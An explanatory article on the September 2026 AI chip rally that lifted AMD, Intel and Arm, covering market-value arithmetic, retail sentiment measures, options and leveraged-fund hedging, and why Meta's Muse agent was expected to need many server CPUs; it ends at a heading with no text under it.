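# Retail Euphoria and Exuberance Warnings in the September 2026 AI Chip Rally

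## What happened to AMD, Intel and Arm shares on 21 September 2026

The September 2026 AI chip rally was a sharp rise in the shares of companies that make or design computer processors. On Monday 21 September, AMD closed with a market value (its share price multiplied by its number of shares) above $1 trillion for the first time. Intel rose about 12% the same day and Arm about 17%. Many investors were betting on Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta had launched in the United States on 8 September, and on the server processors they thought it would need. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, often without a person watching.

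Retail traders, who trade with their own money, turned very bullish. Some commentators warned of exuberance, meaning optimism that pushes prices beyond what the evidence about future profits supports. At the time, nobody had published a measurement of how much processor capacity Muse used.

### The three companies and their chips

AMD, Intel and Arm all earn money from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in computers. Server CPUs run operating systems, browsers, databases and other ordinary programs in data centres. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic for training and running AI models.

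A CPU has a fairly small number of powerful cores that can quickly run a long series of varied instructions in which each step depends on the last. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. GPUs are suited to running AI models, which mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, while CPUs are suited to tasks such as loading a web page or searching a database. AI servers usually contain both, and the CPUs prepare data and send it to the GPUs.

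AMD and Intel make processors that use x86, an instruction set, which is the list of basic commands a chip can execute. Most server software therefore runs on either company's chips, so the two compete directly for the same customers. AMD also sells GPUs, and investors regard it as Nvidia's closest rival in GPUs, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand*. Reuters also reported that AMD had been taking CPU sales from Intel as demand grew for CPUs in servers that handle inference, which means running a finished AI model to answer requests.

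Arm, a British company, uses a different instruction set from AMD and Intel. For most of its history it has licensed designs to other chipmakers and collected a royalty on the chips they sell. Since March 2026 it has also sold its own server chip, so growth in server CPUs can now bring it product sales as well as royalties.

### The closing prices and the value gained

AMD rose 9.95% to close at a record $615.52, as Smith reported in *AMD Stock Crosses $1 Trillion In Market Value For The First Time* (2026). Intel rose 12.14%, to a market value of about $645 billion, and Arm rose 17.16%, to $322.90 a share. Reuters' closing report, published in The Straits Times as *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026), gave nearly the same gains of about 10% for AMD, 12.2% for Intel and 17% for Arm. It also reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor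 Index, which tracks 30 chip companies with US listings, rose 4.3%. Stories from earlier in the day give smaller gains for the index, which was up only 2.7% by late morning.

These percentages are measured from Friday's value. A company worth V at Monday's close after a rise of r was therefore worth V ÷ (1 + r) at Friday's close, and the difference is its gain in dollars.

AMD's market value rose by about $91 billion on 21 September. In June, *AMD stock surge brings $1 trillion status within reach* (Nyaga, 2026) put the price at which AMD would be worth $1 trillion at $613, which implies about 1.631 billion shares. At $615.52, those shares were worth about $1,004 billion, up 9.95% from $913 billion on Friday. Intel's value rose 12.14%, from about $575 billion to $645 billion, a gain of about $70 billion. Arm has roughly 1.06 billion shares, and each gained $47.29, which added about $50 billion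 to its value.

| Company | Rise on 21 September | Value on Friday | Value on Monday | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 9.95% | $913 billion | $1,004 billion | $91 billion |
| Intel | 12.14% | $575 billion | $645 billion | $70 billion |
| Arm | 17.16% | $292 billion | $342 billion | $50 billion |

Together the three companies gained about $211 billion in market value. Share counts change as companies issue stock to employees and buy it back, so the last digit of each figure is uncertain. This hardly affects the gains, but it matters more for AMD's milestone, because on this count the company finished only 0.4% above it. Market value applies the price of the latest trade to every share, including the great majority that did not change hands that day, so the gain does not mean that investors put $211 billion into the three companies.

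AMD became the fourth US chipmaker worth more than $1 trillion, after Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. It was worth more than 1.5 times as much as Intel.

The wider market rose less. The S&P 500 gained 1.49%, and the Nasdaq gained 2.26% to reach its first record close since 2 June. Some details in the Reuters closing report seem at odds with a market-wide frenzy. Investors traded 16.5 billion shares on US exchanges, barely above the recent average of 16.2 billion. Within the S&P 500, 29 companies fell to new lows and only seven reached new highs. Much of the market's rise came from large gains in a few technology companies.

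### From the spring records to September

AMD shares had started 2026 at about $215, based on Reuters's report that they were up 185% for the year at $613.31. Much of the climb came in the spring. The Standard's *AMD shares hit record high spark global chips rally* reports that the chip index rose 3.3% in a day to a record, leaving it up more than 59% for the year. The index had gained more than 38% in April, its best month since at least October 2000. Analysts expected the chipmakers in the S&P 500 to report first-quarter earnings 109.8% higher than a year before. By mid-June AMD had traded as high as $546.

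Chip shares peaked in July and then slumped. The main worry was whether the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, could keep up their AI spending, which chipmakers depend on for revenue. Reuters also pointed to higher oil prices, which it linked to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to expectations that interest rates would stay high for longer.

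AMD's shares fell after its second-quarter results in August. The company forecast revenue for the next quarter above Wall Street's published estimates, but investors had hoped for more, and the share price already reflected high expectations. In September, the shares still traded at about 41 times the profit that analysts expected over the following 12 months, according to Reuters, which implies expected profit of roughly $15 per share. That ratio was high compared with 16.3 for Nvidia and just under 19 for the S&P 500, but ordinary for AMD, whose ten-year average was 44.

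Muse launched on 8 September, and technology shares were turbulent the following week. Leaders of large AI companies set off a global selloff when they warned about AI safety, and the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates for the first time in three years. The Dow Jones index lost 1.7% that week. The Nasdaq nevertheless gained 0.7%, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

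AMD did far better than either. Smith put its five-day rise at about 25%. If Monday was the fifth day, the shares started at about $492 and reached $560 by Friday's close, a gain of about 14%, so more than half of the five-day gain in dollars came before Monday. The five days also began close to the selloff, so part of the 25% was probably a recovery of recent losses.

### The explanations on offer

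Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed the surge in all three shares to optimism about Muse. The product was almost two weeks old by Monday, but its rise to first place among free downloads in Apple's app store was more recent. Ruberry (2026) noted the ranking in *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* and described Meta as a key AMD customer. Wells Fargo had raised its price target for Meta after the launch, and Meta's shares rose 11.4% on Monday.

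The Reuters closing report devoted more space to oil and bonds. Brent crude dipped below $100 a barrel on hopes of a breakthrough in Middle East talks at the United Nations, then settled at $100.34. The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below 5%. Art Hogan, chief market strategist at B. Riley Wealth, said oil and bond yields had both gone from hurting shares to helping them.

Cheaper oil eases inflation, which makes further rate rises less likely. Lower yields raise the present value of distant profits. Discounted at 5% a year, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth $61.39 today; at 4.9% it is worth $61.98, about 1% more. Companies whose profits lie further in the future gain more than that, but a small fall in yields is unlikely to explain most of a 17% rise in one day.

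Some accounts treated Monday chiefly as a rebound. The Brussels Times wrote that investors were returning to AI shares after the previous week's warnings. Thomas Hayes, chairman of the investment firm Great Hill Capital, told Reuters that money was moving back into AI because investors thought nothing else could do well in a slowdown brought on by the Federal Reserve. This does not fit easily with Hogan's explanation that buyers were relieved about interest rates, though both kinds of buyer may have been active that day.

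On 17 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters at an AI summit in Scotland that he expected to sell twice as many chips in the coming year. The company's formal guidance was lower, at 70% revenue growth, with a doubling possible only if Nvidia could get enough supply (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang expects to sell twice as many chips next year*). The two statements do not strictly conflict, because one concerns units and the other revenue. Huang's forecast is indirectly relevant to CPU makers, since GPU servers also need CPUs. Investors had time to act on it before 21 September, and Nvidia shares were already up 2% on the morning of the forecast (Duprey, 2026, *Nvidia Expects Chip Sales to Double in 2027*).

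Separately, Reuters reported on 16 September that the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix was in talks with Intel about making memory chips in the United States. According to Jo (2026), in *SK hynix in talks with Intel over US memory production*, SK Hynix might lease part of Intel's long-delayed factory site in Ohio or form a venture with Intel and large cloud companies that wanted a steady supply of memory. The talks were exploratory, and SK Hynix said it had decided nothing. Intel's shares rose about 4% on the first reports (Moadel, *Intel Rises 4%, SK Hynix Climbs 3% on Reports of Talks*, 2026).

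Diplomacy also played a part. President Trump was to host the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at a state dinner on 24 September, during talks on tariffs and AI regulation. By 17 September, *Tech power players land seat at table for high-stakes dinner* (Revell, 2026) had named Huang, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Tim Cook of Apple among the expected guests. *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (The Straits Times, 2026) later added Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Michael Dell. Chipmakers sell to China and depend on Asian suppliers, so a longer trade truce would help them. But the guest list had been public for days, and it gave investors no particular reason to prefer Arm to any other chip company.

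### Why the rise cannot be divided among the causes

AMD's ten-percentage-point gain cannot be divided reliably among its causes using one day's return, because at least half a dozen unknown effects could have contributed to it. Attributing six points to Muse and two to oil would fit, but so would countless other combinations. The effects may not simply add up, either, because a lower bond yield raises the value of whatever profits investors expect from Muse, and an investor who has just stopped worrying about oil may be more willing to believe a story about AI agents.

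News reports do little to show which explanation is right. Reporters write them within hours, using the day's headlines and conversations with strategists, who seldom know why other people bought. Venema and Reuters, for example, put different causes first when explaining the same market.

If investors had fully absorbed the SK Hynix report on 16 September and Huang's forecast on the 17th, neither should have moved prices on the 21st. But investors sometimes reconsider old news when the mood improves, so Monday's buying could have been a late response to any of it.

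By 11:31 in New York, two hours after trading opened, AMD was already up 9.6% and Intel 11.8%, according to the Reuters story that KSL carried. Those were almost all of their gains for the day. The chip index was up 2.7% at that point and later added another 1.6 points. This suggests that the buying began with the CPU makers and that other chip shares followed, which fits an explanation based on processors slightly better than one based on oil. The evidence is thin, because news about Muse, Iran and other weekend events would all have started to affect prices when trading opened.

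### Comparing the CPU makers with the chip index

News about oil, interest rates, trade with China or AI spending in general should lift most chip shares, so subtracting the index's 4.3% rise from each company's roughly removes its effect. That leaves 5.7 percentage points for AMD, 7.8 for Intel and 12.9 for Arm. Had the three only matched the index, their combined market value would have risen by about $77 billion, $134 billion less than it did.

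The subtraction assumes that each share normally moves one for one with the index, but volatile shares often move further. Economists who study how news affects prices therefore estimate the usual relationship from earlier data and count only the part of the move it doesn't predict. If AMD typically moved one and a half times as far as the index, a 4.3% rise in the index would predict a rise of about 6.5% in AMD, leaving only 3.5 points unexplained.

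An opposite error arises because the index includes the CPU makers. If AMD, Intel and Arm made up 15% of it, a figure chosen purely for illustration, their gains would have supplied about two of its 4.3 points, and the other companies would have risen by only about 2.8%. The index would then understate how far the three outperformed the rest.

Even with both corrections, the comparison would show only that investors had some reason to prefer these three companies, and the reason could have differed for each. AMD sells GPUs as well as CPUs, and Intel had its talks with SK Hynix. Arm is the most informative case because it rose the most and neither explanation applies to it. Qualcomm and Marvell, chip companies better known for other products, gained 4.5% (by late morning) and 5.4%, much closer to the index. This pattern favours an explanation involving server CPUs, and Muse was the most prominent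 one. But the news grouped the three companies together partly because they had risen so much, and the biggest gainers on almost any day will have something in common.

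## How retail optimism was measured and what it showed

Most claims about retail traders' mood come from their social media posts. One widely used source is Stocktwits, a social network for discussing shares, which labels the mood around each share from "extremely bearish" (posters expect a fall) to "extremely bullish" (they expect a rise). No dated Stocktwits reading for AMD, Intel or Arm on 21 or 22 September 2026 has been found, so the claim that retail traders turned very bullish has no public score, previous label or message volume to support it. Stocktwits published readings for AMD and Intel during the year before, which give an idea of how much a top label would have meant.

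### How Stocktwits turns posts into a score

Every share on Stocktwits has its own stream of messages. Members can tag a message as bullish or bearish when they post it, according to Howie Town's *The Stocktwits ‘Sentiment’ Machine*, a post on co-founder Howard Lindzon's blog from when the site began to show weekly changes in mood. Members can also vote on a share, and Stocktwits' help page, *Sentiment*, describes the sentiment reading as the aggregate of those votes. Bruni (2024), in *Chart Advisor*, described the company's data more broadly, as reflecting both the content of messages and the amount of activity around a share.

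Howie Town's *Stocktwits Unique Sentiment Data and NEW Markets Pages* defines three numbers that the site reports for each share, all from 0 to 100. The sentiment score covers posts from the last 24 hours and runs from extremely bearish to extremely bullish. The message volume score covers the same period and runs from extremely low to extremely high. The participation ratio compares the number of accounts posting with the number of messages, and reaches 100 when each of those accounts has posted exactly once. Members can compare each number with its level over the past week, month or year.

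None of these descriptions gives a formula for how Stocktwits combines votes, tags and the wording of untagged posts, so a score of 84 does not necessarily mean that 84% of posters are bullish. They also don't give the boundaries between labels, though news stories that print both the score and the label indicate roughly where some scores fall. Asianet Newsable, an Indian news site that carries Stocktwits stories, described a score of 48 for AMD in October 2025 as "neutral". Stocktwits' *Intel Stock Flashes Sell Signal After 20% Weekly Surge* described a score of 84 for Intel as "extremely bullish".

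The score also depends on whether it counts messages or people. Suppose 40 enthusiasts each post ten bullish messages about a share, while 600 other members post once each and split evenly. Then 700 of the 1,000 messages (70%) are bullish, but only 340 of the 640 members (53%) are. A careful reader could tell from the participation ratio, which would be 64, that some accounts were posting repeatedly, but news stories rarely include it.

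Stories about message volume sometimes give a label such as "high" and sometimes a percentage change. AMD's 24-hour message volume rose 115% before the October reading of 48, but without the starting number, a reader cannot tell whether it went from 100 to 215 messages or from 10,000 to 21,500.

Social Market Analytics' *SMA S-Score Methodology* describes a system that collects messages from Stocktwits and Twitter, keeps those that express a view relevant to trading, and limits Twitter accounts to those the firm considers relevant. The Stocktwits descriptions mention no comparable screening.

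### Earlier readings for AMD and Intel

The table lists ten readings that Stocktwits' reporters published for AMD and Intel between September 2025 and June 2026. None is for Arm.

| Date | Share | Price at the time | Label | Score, where given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2025 | AMD | Down over 4% before the market opened | Bullish | |
| 19 September 2025 | Intel | Up 22.8% the day before | Extremely bullish | |
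| 26 September 2025 | Intel | One-year closing high the day before | Extremely bullish | 82 |
| Late September 2025 | Intel | Up about 20% in a week | Extremely bullish | 84 |
| 2 October 2025 | AMD | Up 1.4% the day before | Neutral | 48 |
| 8 October 2025 | AMD | Up 11.4% | Extremely bullish | |
| 6 January 2026 | AMD | Up 3.2% for the year | Extremely bullish | |
| January 2026 | Intel | Up 9% | Extremely bullish | |
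| Late January 2026 | Intel | Down over 21% since its results | Extremely bullish | |
| 15 June 2026 | AMD | Up over 8%, to a record | Neutral | |

Seven of the ten carry the top label. That probably exaggerates how common the label is, because reporters mostly write about sentiment toward a share when it is in the news. Still, "extremely bullish" was a familiar result for both companies and would not have made 21 September exceptional.

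AMD's reading of 8 October 2025 followed a deal to supply chips to OpenAI. The shares had gained 43% in three days, and Shanthi M (2025), in *AMD Stock Extends 43% Weekly Surge With After-Hours Gains*, reported "extremely high" message volume and posters already looking forward to a price of $400. AMD closed that day at about $236, up 95% since the start of the year, and finished 2025 up 77%. Anyone who bought at the October close had therefore lost about 9% by the end of December, but a buyer who held until 21 September 2026 had 2.6 times the original stake.

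In January 2026, AMD presented new data-centre chips at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. Its sentiment label went from "neutral" on Monday to "extremely bullish" early on Tuesday, with "high" message volume. *AMD Crashes CES 2026 With All-Out Offensive Against Nvidia* (Malik, 2026) quoted one member who wrote "boy I don't own nearly enough AMD" and another who praised the company for having "no hype, just a solid pipeline". The shares were then at about $222. When they later passed $500, Stocktwits' *AMD Worth Nearly As Much As JPMorgan After Stock Breaks $500 Level* quoted a trader who planned to hold "until $1000 before they split". On 15 June they reached $558.37, about two and a half times the January price.

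Yet *AMD Tops $900B Market Cap For First Time* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reported that the label was only "neutral" on 15 June, when AMD's shares were at a record and its market value was above $900 billion for the first time. The 24-hour window may explain this. The story appeared at about 11:40 on a Monday morning in New York, a little over two hours after trading began, so most of the posts in the window could have dated from Sunday and the hours before the opening. A reading taken at the same time on Monday 21 September would have had the same problem, while one taken the following morning would have covered the whole trading day and the evening after it.

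One of AMD's two highest readings therefore preceded a 9% loss in under three months, and the other preceded a gain of about 150% in just over five. Two cases with different time spans are not enough to show whether optimism predicts returns. The company suggests some caution. Its help page recommends using the feature to spot extremes that can come before reversals, and Lindzon wrote on Howie Town that he likes "to zig when others zag".

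### Comments and upvotes on Reddit

The discussion site Reddit has several large forums for traders. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. publishes a list of what it calls the five most discussed shares on these forums, with the number of comments and upvotes (readers' votes of approval) for each. It also labels each share "bullish", "bearish" or "split", and names one share that users are becoming more optimistic about and one that they are becoming less optimistic about.

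The available list closest to the 21 September rally is from 30 September. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Memory stocks dominate Reddit buzz* (2026), the memory maker Micron led with 417 comments, and AMD, Intel and Arm were outside the top five. Traders had had nine days to move on to other shares, so the list is poor evidence of how they felt on the 21st.

Comment counts measure how much attention a share is getting, whether favourable or not. On 1 October, for instance, the sportswear company Nike drew 463 comments and a "bearish" label. Upvotes are closer to a measure of agreement. In *AMD and Nvidia dominate Reddit sentiment as AI chip enthusiasm surges* (2026), 24/7 Wall St. compares the two and reads 608 upvotes on only 65 comments about Reddit's own shares as a sign of conviction. SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, had 452 upvotes on 482 comments and the label "split". The comparison is reasonable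 but limited, because readers also upvote jokes and screenshots of large losses, and can upvote without owning the share.

The ranking is harder to interpret. It isn't based on comments or upvotes alone. On 30 September, SK Hynix ranked above Nvidia with fewer comments (203 against 308), and Amazon ranked fifth with about 1,100 upvotes while Nvidia ranked third with 902. 24/7 Wall St. seems to combine several measures, but it doesn't explain how in its lists.

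24/7 Wall St.'s comment counts are more useful than its commentary, which also contains mistakes. *Micron dominates Reddit trading chatter with 1,071 comments and firmly bullish sentiment* (2026) puts Micron's total above that of the next four shares combined, but those four had 1,212 comments. The October story about AMD calls it the most discussed share of the session, with 301 comments, but also reports 482 for SPY.

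Each list is a snapshot taken at 9:35 a.m. in New York, five minutes after trading opens, so most of the discussion behind it must be older than that day's prices. The mood can also go out of date quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Reddit's retail crowd goes all-in on AI stocks* (2026) listed AMD as "bullish" at 9:35 on 5 November, and the same site's *AMD drops 12.2%, falling to its lowest price level since July* (2026) reported the stock down 12.2% by 9:53.

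### Who posts, and why

People choose whether to post, and those who do are unlikely to resemble retail traders in general. Someone with half their savings in AMD has more reason to write about it than someone who puts part of each month's salary into an index fund. Spectacular results also attract more attention than gains or losses of a few hundred dollars. 24/7 Wall St.'s *A trader banked $16 million on AMD and SOXL* (2026) repeated one Reddit user's account of a $16 million profit, which had drawn 602 upvotes.

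Posters who own a stock also gain if they persuade others to buy it. The trader holding AMD until it reached $1,000 may have believed in that price, but had a reason to post it even if they didn't. The measures described here do not weight posts by the size of the author's position, so a member with two shares counts as much as one with 20,000, and a member with none can still vote.

Automated accounts could also distort the measurements. The participation ratio helps to detect a single account that posts hundreds of times, but not an operator who posts once from each of 500 accounts. Those posts would push the ratio towards 100, the end of the scale that Lindzon calls preferable. There is no evidence that bots distorted the mood around AMD, Intel or Arm in September, but the published numbers are not enough to rule it out.

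Mood also follows price. Stocktwits' *Intel Stock Gets A Trump Bump* (2025) reported that Intel's label jumped from "bearish" to "extremely bullish" on a day its shares rose 22.8% on news of a $5 billion investment by Nvidia. A week later, after another strong run, Shanthi M found the label at "extremely bullish" again, up from "bullish", with message volume 64% higher. In such cases the score adds little information beyond the share price. A top reading for Arm on the evening of 21 September, after a 17% rise, would have been unsurprising, and an observer could have learned little from it about why people had bought.

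The link is loose, however. AMD's shares fell more than 4% in early trading on the day Nvidia's investment in Intel lifted Intel's shares, yet Kumaresan (2025), in *Why Did AMD Stock Fall 4% Today?*, reported that AMD's label had risen from "bearish" to "bullish". Some posters may have seen a chance to buy cheaply.

Intel's sentiment readings from January 2026 are harder to interpret. Stocktwits' *Intel Rallies 9%* reported an "extremely bullish" mood after the shares rose, with some members hoping for $200 a share by the end of the year. Later that month, Intel published disappointing forecasts and its shares fell more than 21% in a few days, but the label was still "extremely bullish", according to Asianet Newsable. The measure may therefore reflect the loyalty of the people who post about Intel more than their view of recent news.

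Bruni argues that attention to a share can also change before its price does. Stocktwits views of Super Micro Computer, a maker of AI servers, rose to 30 times their May 2023 level by February 2024 and then declined, and the share price peaked shortly afterwards. He treats a gap between attention and price as a reason to investigate further. But he chose this example knowing the outcome, and a fair test would also count shares whose prices kept rising after attention faded.

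### Retail purchases

Retail traders' purchases are a stronger test of euphoria than their posts, because posting is free. Vanda Research, a firm that tracks retail trading, and the bank JPMorgan both estimate how much retail traders buy. No estimate from either firm of retail purchases of AMD, Intel or Arm on 21 September has surfaced in coverage of the rally, nor has any broker's count of its customers' orders.

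Analysts have to estimate retail trading because public records of US share trades do not identify the buyer or seller. One common method uses the prices of small orders, many of which brokers send to wholesalers. These trading firms fill them away from the exchanges, often at a price a fraction of a cent better than the best public quote. If the lowest public offer for AMD is $615.52, a retail buyer might pay $615.519. If the highest public bid is $615.50, a retail seller might receive $615.501. An analyst can therefore treat a price just below a whole cent as a probable retail purchase and one just above as a probable retail sale.

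The method misses retail orders that wholesalers fill at whole cents, and it sometimes misclassifies sales as purchases or institutional trades as retail ones. A broker knows exactly what its own customers did, but customers of a trading app popular with people in their twenties may behave differently from those of an older firm that mostly manages retirement savings.

Net purchases, meaning purchases minus sales, are the useful figure. If retail traders bought $3 billion of AMD shares in a day and sold $2.8 billion, their $5.8 billion of trading would look frantic, but they would have added only $200 million to their holdings. Some of the accounts that sounded most bullish might have been among the sellers. The near-normal trading volume across the whole US market on 21 September is not much help, because a rush into three companies could easily go unnoticed in the total.

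### Call options

A trader who expects a stock to rise sharply can buy a call option, a contract that gives the right to buy shares, usually 100, at a fixed price up to a fixed date. The buyer can lose no more than the price of the contract, called the premium, but can gain many times that amount.

AMD's rise shows how much a short-dated call option can gain when a share price jumps. The shares rose 10%, from $560 on the previous Friday to $615.52 at Monday's close. An option to buy them at $600, expiring on Friday 25 September, would have risen to almost five times its value, from about $5.70 to about $27 a share. These estimates use the standard Black–Scholes formula for option prices and assume that traders expected AMD's price to vary at an annual rate of 60%, a figure chosen for illustration.

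Buying calls can also push up the share price. A dealer who sells a call loses money if the shares rise, so dealers usually protect themselves by holding some of the shares. How many they need depends on the option's delta, the amount by which its value changes when the share price moves by a dollar. In the example, delta is about 0.22 on Friday and 0.65 at Monday's close. A dealer would need 22 shares per contract on Friday and 65 on Monday, so they would have to buy 43 more as the price rose. For 10,000 contracts, that is about 430,000 shares, worth about $260 million.

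The effect reverses when prices fall, because delta shrinks and dealers sell the extra shares. It also depends on who holds the options, because many investors sell calls on shares they already own to earn the premium, and a dealer who buys those calls hedges in the opposite direction. A record number of calls traded would therefore not prove that retail traders had bought them or that dealers had to buy shares. No figure for retail purchases of calls on AMD, Intel or Arm on 21 September has been found.

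### Leveraged chip funds

Leveraged funds let investors make a larger bet without using options. A twofold fund aims to return twice the daily percentage change of a share or index, and a threefold fund three times. SOXL, which the Reddit user with the $16 million profit had traded, is a threefold fund that follows an index of chip companies. Such a fund has to buy after a rise and sell after a fall to maintain its daily multiple.

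Suppose a fund has assets A and a multiple L, so that it begins the day with exposure to LA of shares. If the shares return r, the exposure grows to LA(1 + r). The fund's assets grow faster, to A(1 + Lr), so for the next day it needs exposure of LA(1 + Lr). The difference is what it has to buy:

LA(1 + Lr) − LA(1 + r) = L(L − 1) × r × A

A fund with twofold leverage and $1 billion of assets starts with $2 billion of exposure. If the exposure rises 10%, it is worth $2.2 billion and the fund's assets are $1.2 billion. The fund then needs $2.4 billion of exposure, so it buys $200 million. If the exposure instead falls 10% to $1.8 billion, the fund needs $1.6 billion and sells $200 million.

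At a multiple of three, L(L − 1) is six, so the fund would have to buy $600 million of shares after the same rise. Funds that bet against a share also buy when it rises. A fund that aims for the opposite of the daily return has L = −1, so L(L − 1) is two and it must buy as much as a twofold fund of the same size.

The rises on 21 September would have required a twofold fund with $1 billion of assets on Friday to buy about $199 million of AMD, $243 million of Intel or $343 million of Arm. No figures for the assets of such funds in September have surfaced, so their total purchases cannot be calculated. The formula also leaves out money that investors add or withdraw. If holders of the twofold fund in the earlier example had withdrawn $100 million after the 10% rise, the remaining $1.1 billion would have required $2.2 billion of exposure, which the fund already had, so it would have bought nothing.

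These funds often get their exposure through swaps, contracts under which a bank pays them the return on the shares. The bank normally hedges by buying the shares, so the demand still reaches the market. Most of that buying tends to come near the close, when the size of the day's move is almost certain. AMD's rise was nearly complete before noon, so the funds' own late purchases can hardly explain it, though other traders may have bought early because they expected the funds to follow.

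## Why investors expected Muse to need many server processors

A chatbot relies mainly on GPUs, but Muse also needs a computer where it can open web pages, run programs and keep files. Meta therefore gives each user a virtual machine, a computer created in software that shares a physical server and its CPUs with other virtual machines. Investors reasoned that Meta would need many more CPUs if Muse became popular, and that rival companies would launch agents with similar needs.

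The argument that AI agents increase demand for CPUs predated Muse. Stokel-Walker (2026) made it in June in *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible*, and in August the financial data company FactSet (2026) examined what it called a CPU "supercycle". AMD, Intel and Arm shares had already risen more than 50% since early in the year. Muse was new in September because it was an agent for the general public from a company whose apps reach billions of people.

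### How Meta designed Muse

People give Muse jobs by messaging it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists sending email, booking travel, filling in forms and negotiating among its abilities. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and contacts them when something changes or when it needs approval for a purchase or an email. Most use is free. The investment newsletter UncoverAlpha put the free allowance at up to 100 million tokens a week in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram* (2026). A token is a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month.

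The virtual machine runs Linux and has its own browser. Sheasha (2026), a vice-president at Meta, wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that the machine has enough processing power to compile code, run several sub-agents at once and carry out scheduled jobs. Sheasha also wrote that the agent and its tools run in a sealed compartment inside each machine, while passwords and safety software stay outside that compartment. A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything that Muse sends to the internet.

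Muse Spark, the AI model that decides what Muse should do, runs elsewhere in Meta's data centres, and the virtual machine sends it the text it needs. The Japanese technology site XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026) adds that the browser may also run outside the user's machine. A different server would then run the browser, but it would still use a CPU to do so. XenoSpectrum also found that a user's files persist even though the same virtual machine does not run all the time. A machine that stops between jobs can free capacity for other users, which affects how many processors Muse needs.

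### One dinner invitation, step by step

In a report of 6 October, Citi's analysts gave the example of a user who asks Muse to find a restaurant, check the calendar and draft an invitation to some friends. 龙 summarised the report in *Meta Muse对GPU和CPU意味着什么？* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The phone sends the message to the virtual machine. A program there, called the harness, combines the request, the earlier conversation, the friends' dietary restrictions and a list of available tools into a text for the model. Safety software inspects this text before the machine sends it to Muse Spark. Assembling the text takes a CPU very little time.

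Muse Spark processes the text on a GPU and produces an instruction, such as to search for restaurants with a table for six on Friday. The CPUs in the GPU server only queue the request and supply the data.

The harness then opens a web page in the browser. A CPU unpacks the page, runs its scripts and works out its layout, which is probably the heaviest CPU work in the task. Sentinel checks the destination and contents of each outgoing request. If the restaurant's site requires a login, another program inserts the real password at the last moment, so the agent never sees it. The harness sends a text description of the page back to Muse Spark, and the GPU starts work again.

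Checking the calendar takes less computing. The virtual machine requests Friday's appointments from the calendar service and waits for a reply. A GPU then compares the appointments with the free tables and writes the invitation. Muse must get the user's approval before sending it, which may take hours. Once the user agrees, a CPU emails the invitation and records what happened.

Citi assumed that a task like this takes about eight calls to the model. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to process the growing conversation from the start. Agents therefore increase demand for GPUs as well as CPUs. The division of work between the two chips is not quite exact, because the safety software uses its own models and classifiers, which could run on either.

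The time a task takes is a poor guide to the CPU capacity it needs. If a restaurant's web page takes ten seconds to load and Meta's CPU spends nine of them waiting for the restaurant's server, the CPU works for one second at most. Compiling a program could keep several cores busy for minutes, while rewriting a letter would hardly use them.

### From downloads to AMD's profits

To get from a popular app to higher profits at AMD, an investor needs estimates of the number of users, the tasks each one requests, the CPU time per task, the servers Meta must add, AMD's share of those servers, and the price and profit margin of each chip. The first part of the calculation is:

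cores needed = users × tasks per user per day × CPU seconds per task ÷ (86,400 × average utilisation)

A day has 86,400 seconds, and utilisation is the fraction of that time that cores are busy. It has to be well below 100%, because people make more requests at some hours than at others.

Citi's October report assumed 100 million daily users with 12 agent tasks each a day. If each task kept one core busy for a minute and utilisation were 30%, both illustrative figures, Meta would need about 2.8 million cores, or 22,000 chips with 128 cores each. FactSet gives a list price of $13,000 to $14,000 for AMD's and Intel's flagship server CPUs, so the chips would cost roughly $290 million. If each task used ten minutes of CPU time, they would cost $2.9 billion. Idle virtual machines can also tie up memory and processor capacity, which would raise the cost further.

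By 21 September investors had some evidence of how many people were using Muse. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Muse passed 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days, a figure cited the next day in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). Some people who download an app never use it again, while others reach Muse through the web or WhatsApp without downloading anything. Even if every download had produced a daily user, Muse would have had a fortieth of the audience in Citi's example.

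There was less evidence about how many tasks each user would run. UncoverAlpha cited a post in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that early users were using Muse ten times as much as its testers had. He didn't say how much the testers had used it, and people who try an agent in its first days are likely to be unusually keen.

Investors had no published figures for CPU time per task or for how many servers Meta would have to add to those it already owned. Without them, the size of any new order is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, however many people download the app.

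It was easier to argue that AMD would get a share of any order, since Meta was one of its largest server customers. On 25 September, after the rally, *Meta Muse runs agents on AMD EPYC Turin hosts with two cores* (Roach, 2026) reported that Muse was running on AMD processors. But Meta had other options. It had helped design Arm's new server chip, the AGI CPU, whose production revenue FactSet expected to begin in early 2027, and it had agreed to be the main customer for a Qualcomm processor due in late 2028. A short item on the Chinese financial site 中财网, *Muse引爆个人Agent革命 CPU需求进入爆发拐点* (2026), reported that Meta was deploying millions of AMD's EPYC chips and had signed up for tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's own server processor. Graviton uses Arm's designs, so Arm could also benefit from that agreement. Intel had the weakest connection to Muse, and its 12% rise makes most sense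 as a bet on CPU demand in general.

Intel's data-centre revenue grew 59% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. FactSet split this into a 9% rise in the number of server chips sold and a 48% rise in the average price, which rose mostly because customers chose more expensive chips with more cores. AMD, by contrast, attributed about two-thirds of its expected growth to selling more chips.

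### How many CPUs for each GPU

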